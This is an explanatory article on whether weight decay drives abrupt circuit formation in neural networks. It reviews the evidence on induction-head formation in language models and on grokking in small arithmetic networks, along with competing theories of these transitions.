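# Abrupt circuit formation in language models without weight decay as its cause

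## Weight decay, circuits and what it means to drive a transition

In abrupt circuit formation, an internal mechanism that was absent or very weak develops within a short part of a neural network's training. In language models, the best-studied case is the induction head, a component that finds the previous occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. Similar jumps occur in small networks that learn arithmetic, where a common explanation gives the central role to weight decay. Weight decay is a routine part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step.

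A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The loss measures how badly the predictions fit the text. At each position, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient on a batch of text (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

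Most current language models are transformers, in which attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. For each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every earlier position. The better the match, the more of that earlier position's content the head copies forward. Heads in later layers can use the output of heads in earlier layers, so several heads together can perform a computation that none could perform alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made of components such as heads and the connections between them, that jointly contributes to some behaviour. More loosely, a circuit is a set of weights and heads that together do one identifiable job. A transition is a change in a model's circuits or behaviour that takes up only a short part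 of training. It often comes right after a plateau, a stretch in which the loss barely falls.

### The weight-decay update and its timescale

Weight decay adds one operation to gradient descent. At every step each weight shrinks by a small fixed fraction, and the usual gradient step comes on top:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·(gradient step)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of weight decay, and λ = 0 turns it off. For plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The gradient of this penalty is λw, so a descent step with learning rate η subtracts ηλw from the weights.

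The equivalence does not hold for Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, therefore removed the shrinking from the gradient and applied it separately. In their version, AdamW, which is now standard, the "gradient step" above is Adam's rescaled gradient. Values of λ are not always comparable between papers. The product ηλ in the formula follows PyTorch and other major libraries, but Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, note that the original AdamW paper wrote the decay differently.

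How fast does the shrinking work? Suppose the gradients were zero, so that decay acted alone. After t steps a weight that started at w₀ would be

w_t = (1 − ηλ)^t · w₀ ≈ e^(−ηλt) · w₀

The approximation is very good because ηλ is tiny. After t = 1/(ηλ) steps, the exponent is −1 and the weight has fallen to e⁻¹, or about 37%, of its starting size. This number of steps is the weight-decay timescale. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.05, it is 20,000 steps. At these settings, decay alone would remove about 5% of a weight in the first 1,000 steps and about 22% in the first 5,000.

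The timescale τ = 1/(ηλ) still applies in real training, where gradients are not zero. Wang and Aitchison show that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates, in which an update made k steps ago counts in proportion to e^(−k/τ). So τ is roughly the number of steps for which an update still contributes noticeably to the weights, and a circuit that the gradient no longer maintains fades on this timescale.

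The learning rate η changes during a run, which complicates the calculation. It usually climbs from near zero to its peak during a warm-up and falls again later. The shrinkage then depends on λ times the total of all the learning rates so far, so a linear warm-up of 2,000 steps shrinks the weights only as much as 1,000 steps at the peak. *Straight to Zero* (2025), a paper on learning-rate schedules, calls 1/(ηλ) a rough timescale because the value of ηλ at one moment does not determine how much each past update still contributes. The schedule matters more in AdamC, a variant of AdamW in which the decay coefficient follows the learning rate in most layers, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025). In AdamC, according to a derivation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the weights' approach to their steady size depends on the accumulated square of the learning rate,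 and the warm-up contributes little.

If a transition happens early, say at step 1,000, and weight decay acts on a timescale of 20,000 steps, decay has had little time to erode anything. It could still play a role, since a weak, steady pull can tip a near-even balance, but it is unlikely to have caused the transition by slowly eroding an established rival circuit.

The strength of weight decay also differs a good deal between the settings that people compare. Language-model pretraining mostly uses λ = 0.1, which *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes as a kind of default. The main setting for the arithmetic networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) is λ = 1. At equal learning rates, this makes the decay timescale ten times shorter than in pretraining.

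### Explicit regularization and implicit bias

Weight decay is the usual example of explicit regularization, which is a term or rule added to training to constrain the model. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is another example. Implicit bias is a tendency toward some solutions over others that comes from the optimizer, the starting weights or the architecture, without any added term or rule.

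*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a simple case, linear regression with more parameters than examples. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the data with zero loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training finds. Gradient descent with very small steps ends at the one closest to where it started. If it started near zero, it ends with small weights, even without a penalty on large ones. Much less is known about networks like those used in practice. Vardi writes that the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks, which include image networks with skip connections, is not well understood. Transformers also have skip connections.

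Explicit weight decay and implicit bias can have the same effect. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat an implicit bias as a hidden penalty. They look for a term R such that minimizing the loss plus R would give the same weights as the biased procedure gives on the loss alone. In theory, early stopping, which ends training before the loss has converged, should act like a penalty that is quadratic in the weights, much as weight decay does. Setting λ to zero therefore removes one source of pressure towards small weights but may leave others. If a transition still occurs at λ = 0, explicit decay was unnecessary for it, but some built-in preference for simple solutions may still have contributed.

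### Repeated data and single-epoch training

An epoch is one pass through the training set. Small arithmetic networks train for thousands of epochs on a few thousand examples, whereas most language-model pretraining lasts only one. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) describe the difference in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. An optimizer that reuses its samples takes steps on the empirical loss, which is the average over the examples in the training set. One that gets fresh samples at every step takes steps on the population loss, which is the average over everything the data source could produce.

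When a network trains repeatedly on a small set of examples, memorizing competes strongly with learning a general rule. In addition modulo 113, for example, sums wrap round like hours on a clock. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and a network that trains on 30% of them sees about 3,800 examples again and again. A circuit that stores the answers one by one lowers the training loss just as well as a circuit that adds, because each stored answer is used again on every later pass. The training loss therefore can't determine which circuit the network ends up with, so some other factor must. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* points to complexity, which grows with the number of examples for memorizing but stays constant for the general rule. With enough examples, memorizing becomes the more complex solution, and weight decay then favors the general rule.

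In single-epoch training, memorizing an example helps only if it recurs, and most examples do not. Memorizing a sentence from batch 500 does not lower the loss on batch 501, whereas learning a rule that holds across texts helps on both. The gradient therefore favors the rule even without weight decay. Limited capacity also favors rules over memorization. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They cite a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. If the estimate holds at that size, the model can store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one part in 1,900 of its training data. Even compressed tenfold, the data would be nearly 200 times larger than the model's capacity.

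Single-epoch training removes the competing circuit on which the explanation for arithmetic tasks depends, a memorizing circuit that fits the training data as well as the general one does. The removal is incomplete because web text contains duplicates, and storing a passage that appears a hundred times can lower a model's training loss. Two circuits that both work on new text could also still compete.

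It also changes what weight decay does. Han and colleagues describe weight decay as a regularizer that improves performance on unseen data in multi-epoch training, but as an aid to stable and efficient optimization in single-epoch pretraining. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, go further and argue that in one-pass training it has no regularizing effect and acts by changing the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖. A step of fixed length turns a short weight vector through a larger angle than a long one, so smaller weights change direction faster. On this account, weight decay could still affect transitions, but through the effective learning rate rather than by penalizing some circuits more than others.

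### Three tests for a driver

The question is whether explaining the early transitions in language models requires weight decay, or whether optimization dynamics, text statistics and loss geometry suffice. Barez and colleagues caution that current studies have not shown that quantitative results from grokking, the delayed generalization seen in small networks, carry over to large-scale pretraining. The two settings differ in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

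Almost any ordinary pretraining run in which a transition might appear used weight decay, because λ = 0.1 is the default. Showing that weight decay caused the transition requires runs with other settings, because a causal claim is about what would have happened under those settings. Adam and learning-rate warm-up were usually on as well, so the coincidence is no more evidence for weight decay than for either of them. A driver here means a factor whose removal prevents a transition, or whose strength determines when the transition happens or which circuit results. Each part of this definition can be tested.

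The most direct test is to train with λ = 0 and see whether the transition still occurs. If it clearly does, weight decay is not necessary for it. A missing transition is harder to interpret, because the run must be long enough to rule out a late one. The run must also stay stable, and D'Angelo and colleagues warn that training in low numerical precision can diverge without weight decay. Any other explicit regularizer, such as dropout, should be off too.

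If a transition happens only after weight decay has worn down a competing circuit, the delay should scale with 1/(ηλ), so doubling λ should roughly halve it. The informative comparison varies λ and holds η fixed, because η affects the pace of all learning and would move the transition under almost any theory. Even a clean shift with λ is ambiguous, because λ also changes the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖. A suitable control is a run without weight decay whose learning-rate schedule reproduces the η/‖w‖ of the decayed run, a design that D'Angelo and colleagues use to study the loss curve. If the transition moves just as far in the control, weight decay affects the timing through step size rather than competition between circuits.

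Testing whether λ determines which circuit a model ends up using requires looking inside the trained models and comparing their final mechanisms. The loss curve is not enough, because two runs can reach the same loss with different circuits, or different losses with the same circuit. The runs also need to be compared at similar stages of learning. Otherwise, a model that is only learning more slowly will look like one that has learned a different solution.

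Weight decay might speed up a transition without being necessary for it. It might also determine whether a circuit lasts, even if it plays no part in the circuit first appearing.

### Four views of the cause

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops the regularization view for small networks. On this view, two circuits can both fit the training data, and weight decay shifts the network towards the one that reaches low loss with smaller weights. On the optimization view, gradient descent alone produces the jump, because each part of a circuit is nearly useless until the other parts exist, so the gradients start small and then grow together. On the data view, statistics of the text, such as how often patterns repeat within a passage, determine whether and when a circuit forms. On the degeneracy view, a transition is a move between regions of weight space that differ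 in how freely the weights can change without changing the loss.

These views overlap. The text could determine whether a circuit is useful while the optimizer determines how suddenly it appears, and a measure of degeneracy could detect the change whatever caused it. The views conflict most over λ, because only the version of the regularization view in which weight decay selects the circuit requires the transition to depend on λ.

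## How induction heads form: the observed change

Much of the work on early transitions in language models goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study of 34 models over the course of training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early and within a short period of training. During the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text.

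### A repeated name, step by step

In the text "The Dursleys were rich, but the Durs", the surname consists of three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". After the second "urs", the model should predict "leys", because "leys" followed "urs" the first time. An induction circuit makes this prediction with two heads, one in an earlier layer and one in a later layer.

The model keeps a running vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds its output to that vector. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. At the first "leys", it adds the information that the preceding token was "urs", so the vector there now encodes both tokens.

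The induction head is in the later layer. At the second "urs", its query encodes the current token, "urs". Its key at each earlier position encodes the preceding token, so the query best matches the key at the first "leys". The head attends to that position and copies the token there, which raises the probability of "leys".

This procedure does not depend on the particular name, so it works for surnames absent from the model's training data and even for random strings of tokens. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into five computations, and a fault in any of them spoils the prediction. The previous-token head has to attend one position back and copy what is there. The induction head has to read its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the running vector, match query to key, and copy the result to the output.

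Some models connect the two heads differently. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the later head attends to the token right after that copy. This version also needs two heads in different layers.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how complete this description is for two-layer models in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Scherlis replaced each head's real attention with an idealized version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Perfect previous-token attention preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attention to exact matches (and to the first token of the text) preserved about 65%, and matches on two consecutive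 tokens added another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at the first "leys" depends only on that token and its position, because no earlier head has added the information that "urs" came before it. A head can still learn that "leys" often follows "urs", but it cannot pick out whichever token followed "urs" in this text.

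Could a one-layer model get around this by being big? Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that its size would have to grow in proportion to the length of the text. For a model with h heads, embedding dimension m (the length of each position's vector) and p bits of precision per number, solving the task on n tokens requires

h · m · p ≥ c · n

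for some constant c. With two layers, one head in each is enough, the dimension can stay fixed, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

The proof uses a text of k pairs of symbols followed by a final question mark. The second symbol of each pair is a bit, 0 or 1. One pair has a question mark as its first symbol, and the model must output the bit that follows it. In a single layer, the attention score of a bit cannot depend on the symbol before it. Each head's summary of the bits, which is a weighted average plus a total weight, is therefore the same whichever pair contains the question mark. Since the model must be able to recover any of the k bits from these summaries, together they must carry at least k bits of information, and their capacity is roughly h · m · p.

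The theorem describes how the required size grows with length, so it does not rule out a one-layer solution in some real models. The small models in the study by Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer and a width of 768. With 16-bit numbers, the product h · m · p would be about 147,000, far more than their context of 8,192 tokens. A large one-layer solution might exist at that size, but training did not produce one. The one-layer models never formed induction heads, and in-context learning barely developed in them.

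### What changes during training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning with a simple score, the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th:

score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

They also write the score with the opposite sign. By token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear, so the score mostly reflects what the model gains from the next 450 tokens. Early in training the score was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the probability the model gives the correct token is, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, compared with about 1.16 times for a score of 0.15.

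The score leveled off at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range the score measures. The mechanism may still change while the score is flat, because loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and taking another 0.4 nats off a lower loss is probably harder.

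The paper's main text places the jump between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Its training details give 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. The small models processed about a million tokens per step, so the first range corresponds to roughly steps 2,400–4,800 of a 10,000-step run, and the second to roughly steps 1,000–3,000.

Induction heads appeared in the same window. To detect them, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and computed each head's prefix-matching score, which is how much attention it gave to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. Because the tokens were random, ordinary word statistics could not help predict the next one. In models with more than one layer, some heads' scores rose sharply just as in-context learning improved.

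The change also appears in the training loss as a small bump, where the curve falls more steeply than before or after. This is the only place in training where the curve is not convex. The loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities are invisible in it, so a visible bump implies that a large share of predictions changed.

Predictions of individual tokens suggest more specifically what changed. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better during the transition at predicting "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in the model would not explain the worse prediction, but newly learned copying would.

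The timing alone doesn't show that one change causes the other. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may instead be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which makes several mechanisms possible, including induction heads.

### Moving the transition with smeared keys

If the difficulty of building a two-head circuit holds back in-context learning, then an easier route to the circuit should bring the jump forward. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change to the architecture, which they call a smeared key. For head h at position j, the new key is a mixture of two ordinary keys:

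k_j ← σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)

Here α is a number that each head learns in training, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. When σ(α) is close to 1, the head behaves normally. When it is close to 0, the key at "leys" is the key of the token before it, "urs". The mixture replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for an induction head.

One-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition, unlike ordinary one-layer models. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than their controls. If induction heads had been only one of several major sources of in-context learning, part of the improvement should still have happened at the original time, but none appeared to.

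Architecture is therefore one cause of the transition. The models and their training differed from the controls only in the keys, so the transition moved without any change in regularization. However, the experiment covered only one- and two-layer models. In a large model, the same change to the keys could speed up the formation of induction heads while other mechanisms contributed much of the gain.

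### Removing heads from trained models

Ablation means removing a component and measuring the effect on the model. Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in their small models, at snapshots throughout training. For each ablation, they ran the model once to save all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads' attention patterns fixed to the saved ones. This procedure measures the effect of the content a head passes on, but it misses most of the previous-token head's contribution to induction because that head mainly steers another head's attention.

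Some of the small models had only attention layers, while others also had MLP layers, which process each position separately and are part of any standard transformer. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. The output of an attention-only model is close to a sum of contributions from its heads, so the effect of removing one is easy to interpret. The effect is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because removing a head can disturb later computations in which the head has no real role.

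Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the large models, which would have been expensive. They also had few snapshots of these models, since they saved one only each time the number of steps doubled. For the models with up to 16 layers, only one snapshot, at about 4.3 billion tokens, falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The snapshots therefore show that prefix matching and the score rose within the same broad interval, but not which rose first. The table gives their rating of the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

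| Models | Size | Snapshots per run | Head ablations | Rating by Olsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 1–6 layers | 200 | Yes | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | 1–6 layers | 200 | Yes | Medium, causal |
| Full-scale | 13 million–13 billion parameters | 14–15 | No | Medium, correlational |

Later studies ablated heads in larger models, and their results narrow the claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed between 1% and 20% of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured both the score used by Olsson and colleagues and few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model solves a task after seeing ten worked examples in the prompt. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. When they left the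 strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares removing the top 1% and 3% of induction heads with removing random heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Yin and Steinhardt complicate the results of such earlier experiments by attributing the drop in few-shot accuracy largely to heads that also behave like function-vector heads.

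The order reverses on the loss-based score. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, though the gap shrank with size. In their smallest models, removing either type did little more harm than removing random heads. This result fits poorly with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models, but the two teams removed heads in different ways, and when Yin and Steinhardt removed one type, they kept the heads that ranked highest on the measure for the other type.

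Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in models of about 3 billion parameters, and their position-by-position results help explain it. The damage from removing induction heads grows along the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levels off after the early tokens. The score is the difference between the losses at token 50 and token 500, so it measures only damage that differs between those positions. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing induction heads harmed the score more, but removing function-vector heads raised the loss on late tokens more.

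There is now causal evidence that induction heads support the loss-based score in much larger models, not just small ones. But this evidence comes from ablating fully trained models, so it cannot show that the formation of these heads produced the jump early in training. For large models, the evidence for that claim is still the timing and the analogy with small models. The dispute over few-shot learning doesn't cast doubt on the transition itself, which is a sudden rise in prefix matching and in the loss-based score.

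### Weight decay and the training schedule

Weight decay was on when the transition happened. In the small models, Olsson and colleagues reduced it at step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens. They place the transition in those models between 1 and 3 billion tokens, well before the reduction. Even by the range in their main text, the reduction came at the very end of the transition, too late to have started it.

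The loss curves of all the small models deviate slightly at exactly the step where weight decay was reduced. A sharper bend appears in a measure of how strongly each head matches the current token against the token before each earlier position. This measure is computed directly from the weights and grows with their size, so weaker decay could raise it without changing what the circuit does. The bend shows that weight decay affects the weights of an existing induction circuit, but not that it helped create the circuit.

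A scheduled change appears at the same step in every model, but the transition in which induction heads form did not. Smeared keys made it happen earlier under the same schedule, and ordinary one-layer models trained on that schedule never went through it.

Learning-rate warm-up may have affected the timing of the transition. The learning rate climbed over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the small models' transition, and no other scheduled change coincided with it. Warm-up was not sufficient to cause the transition, though, because the one-layer models also had warm-up and did not go through it.

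The models never saw the same training data twice, so a circuit that memorized examples would have helped little. Olsson and colleagues also trained a set of small models on internet books alone, and the transition developed in the same way. However, all models trained on the same dataset saw its examples in the same order, which could make the timing of the transition look more uniform. Later work uses properties of the training data and setup to predict when induction heads form.

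These facts rule out a change in the weight-decay schedule as the trigger. They provide much less evidence about the effect of weight decay that is constant from the first step. Constant weight decay could have been necessary for the transition, changed its timing through the effective learning rate, or made no difference. The published curves are compatible with all three possibilities. The study had one run per model and no series of runs designed to compare values of λ.

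## The regularization view: weight decay favours the cheaper circuit

In 2021, Power and colleagues found that small transformers learning arithmetic could get every training example right, do badly on unseen examples for a long time, and then suddenly get almost all of those right too. They called this grokking. Training accuracy was already perfect, so it was unclear what was still changing inside the network.

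Later work has either built on or argued against two papers from 2023. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside a grokked network and tracked its growth during training. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that weight decay drives the switch from memorization to generalization by favouring a circuit that needs smaller weights than the memorizing one, once such a circuit is available.

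### Inside a network that groks

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Every step used the whole training set, so one epoch was one step. With learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1, the weight-decay timescale 1/(ηλ) was 1,000 steps. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about step 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%.

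The trained network adds by rotation. It represents a number a as an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going once round the circle takes care of the wrapping. The network computes the combined angle with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. A single value of k would hardly be enough, because the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k, and the five waves all peak together only at the correct answer. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance. Deleting all the others slightly improved it.

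Once they knew the final circuit, they could look for it at earlier steps. They removed the five frequencies from the output and measured how much the training loss rose, which shows how much the network already depended on rotation. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the training data and did not use the frequencies. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, it depended on them more and more and its weights shrank, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. In a clean-up phase between steps 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss finally dropped.

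So the sudden improvement came after the rotation circuit had largely formed. Until the clean-up, the memorizing weights added wrong scores on unseen sums, and these outweighed the right ones. In a run with λ = 0, the network never grokked, and its dependence on the five frequencies did not grow. Smaller positive values of λ only slowed grokking.

### What makes a circuit cheap

A logit is the raw score a network gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities. Even when the network gets every training answer right, raising the correct answer's logit still lowers the loss, so the gradient keeps pushing the weights up while weight decay pushes them down. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logit with a smaller weight norm.

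Suppose either of two circuits could produce a correct logit of 10 on every training example. The memorizing circuit needs a norm of 50 and the general circuit a norm of 30. Under the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the memorizing circuit has a penalty of 1,250λ and the general circuit 450λ. Replacing the memorizing circuit with the general one therefore lowers the penalty by 800λ without changing the training predictions.

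Training has to make this replacement gradually, so the costs in between matter. Assume that the circuits use separate weights, and that doubling a circuit's weights quadruples its output, as in a simple two-layer network. A circuit that supplies a share s of the logit then needs √s times its full norm. If s is the memorizing circuit's share, the total cost is

(λ/2) · [50²s + 30²(1 − s)] = λ(450 + 800s)

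Each percentage point of the logit that moves to the general circuit lowers the penalty by 8λ, until no memorization is left. If output were proportional to the weights, as in a one-layer network, the solution with the lowest penalty would be a mixture with about 26% memorization. Varma and colleagues prove that both outcomes can occur in a similar simplified model.

Efficiency produces a delay only if the network also learns the general circuit more slowly. Otherwise, the network would use that circuit from the start. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues gave the two circuits equal learning speeds, and the delay disappeared. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the other, it never grew. They don't settle why general circuits develop slowly in real networks.

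The theory's most distinctive predictions concern the size of the training set. Only the memorizing circuit needs a larger norm with each new example, so there should be a critical size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. In the example above, if the memorizing circuit's squared norm grew in proportion to the number of examples, the two circuits' weight decay penalties would be equal at 36% of the original training set. Below that size, weight decay would favour memorization.

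Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and training them further on only some of the same examples. Below a certain number of examples, test accuracy collapsed to near zero, which they called ungrokking. The further training added no new data and the networks already had the general circuit, so slow learning can't explain the loss. Near that number of examples, they also found semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises late but stops partway. It was clear in at least 6 of 200 runs, one of which ended at 83% test accuracy. They had predicted ungrokking and suggested that semi-grokking was possible before seeing either, which is unusually good support for a theory of training.

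Since λ multiplies both penalties, it cancels when they are compared. The critical size should therefore not depend on λ, and in the ungrokking experiments the curves for different values of λ almost coincided. Nanda and colleagues found that networks adding modulo 53 never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5, which looks inconsistent with this. The runs at λ = 1 were probably too short, because grokking takes far longer as the training set shrinks. On this theory, having weight decay at all determines which circuit wins, while its strength mainly affects how soon that happens.

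### Newer evidence from 2026

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, give weight decay a second role, which is to help build the general solution. They study networks trained with squared loss, the squared distance between output and target. Decay holds the outputs slightly short of their targets even after the network has fitted the training set. Along a given direction of the output, the missing fraction is

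Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where Λ measures how easily the network can currently change its output in that direction, D is 2 for a network with one hidden layer, and λ is suitably normalized. With λ = 0.01, the fraction is about 2% when Λ = 1 but 50% when Λ = 0.02. The remaining error is thus largest, relative to the target, where the network's features are least suited to the task, and it drives the growth of better features. At λ = 0 it would vanish.

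They trained an 84×90 grid of small networks on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of learning rate η and weight decay λ. Among the networks that generalized, the time at which test accuracy started to rise scaled as 1/(ηλ). Very strong decay prevented networks from generalizing, or even from fitting the training data. A 42×45 grid of one-block transformers showed the same scaling, although the theory does not strictly apply to them.

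This scaling is good evidence that weight decay sets the pace, but it does not show that circuits compete. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives nearly the same law for linear models, which have fixed features and no circuits to choose between. In such a model, some changes to the weights affect predictions on unseen data but not on the training set. The gradient is zero in those directions, so only decay acts on them, and whatever the initial weights put there fades slowly. With momentum β, the delay is approximately

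(1 − β)/(ηλ) · log(initial size / tolerable size)

In a modular-addition experiment, the measured delay followed the predicted scaling closely.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) extends the comparison to tasks that look more like language. One is Dyck-1, a language of balanced brackets, in which a two-layer transformer has to track how deeply the brackets are nested. It grokked with all three random seeds at λ = 1.0, between steps 600 and 1,400, and with none at λ = 0. A larger transformer that translated commands such as "jump left twice" into actions showed the same pattern. Across these tasks and modular arithmetic, all 24 runs with weight decay grokked, compared with 1 of 24 without.

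The bracket task differs from pretraining in that the network saw the same 50 training sequences over and over. A follow-up, *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), shows that weight decay is not needed to keep the solution. When Xu turned it off after grokking, test accuracy was 97%, compared with 98% when it was left on. Xu concludes that decay drives the later compression of the network rather than generalization. However, the runs with no decay from the start suggest that the network still needed it to reach the solution.

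### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection is that some networks grok without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) shows this for modular arithmetic and for a regression task with a polynomial target. The weight norm rose during training, so a move toward smaller weights cannot explain the grokking.

Their alternative starts from lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network is almost a linear model:

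f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here f is the output, x is the input and w₀ is the initial weights. The features, given by ∇f(w₀, x), stay fixed from the start. A lazy network can fit much of its training set with these nearly random features, but it generalizes badly if they do not suit the task. Grokking happens when the network later enters the rich regime and learns new features.

Kumar and colleagues control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the features change late and the delay is long. When α is small, grokking disappears. Adjusting α also eliminated grokking in the transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking through the size of the initial weights, which the two accounts explain differently. Large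 initial weights give decay more to remove, but they also make a network lazier.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, strip the problem down to a model they can solve. One input feature always reveals the label, but its strength ε is small. Many noise features happen to correlate with the labels in the training set. The model fits the noise quickly and learns the real feature over a time of order 1/ε, so it can grok with λ = 0. Decay can even do harm. The real feature's final contribution, which should be 1, is

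max(0, 1 − λ/(εq))

where q is roughly the share of the labels' variation that the noise features cannot fit. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, q is about 0.1 and the contribution falls to zero at λ = 0.001. A weak feature needs large weights, so here the general solution is the expensive one. Weight decay favors whatever is cheap, and that is not always what generalizes.

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay their paper's biggest limitation and conclude that the explanation is incomplete, though not wrong. They suggest that gradient descent has an implicit bias toward the circuit that weight decay favours, and that the speed of the switch depends on both this bias and explicit decay. If so, grokking would slow down as λ falls but would not necessarily stop at λ = 0.

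Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, support a broader version of the idea. Small penalties that favor sparse or low-rank weights also produce grokking, with a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength), and extra depth can provide a similar bias without a penalty. The ordinary weight norm often rises in these experiments, so the favored circuit need not have a small norm. But the broader version is harder to refute, because almost any network that generalizes could have some hidden bias toward doing so.

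Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) argue in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that weight decay plays a larger role. Citing earlier work by Lyu and colleagues, they say that without it the transition tends to come much later and less sharply, and that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression requires it. In their analysis, the network first settles where the gradient of the training loss is zero. After a time of order 1/λ, weight decay starts to move it slowly along the set of such solutions toward smaller weights. Without decay (λ = 0), it would stay where it first settled.

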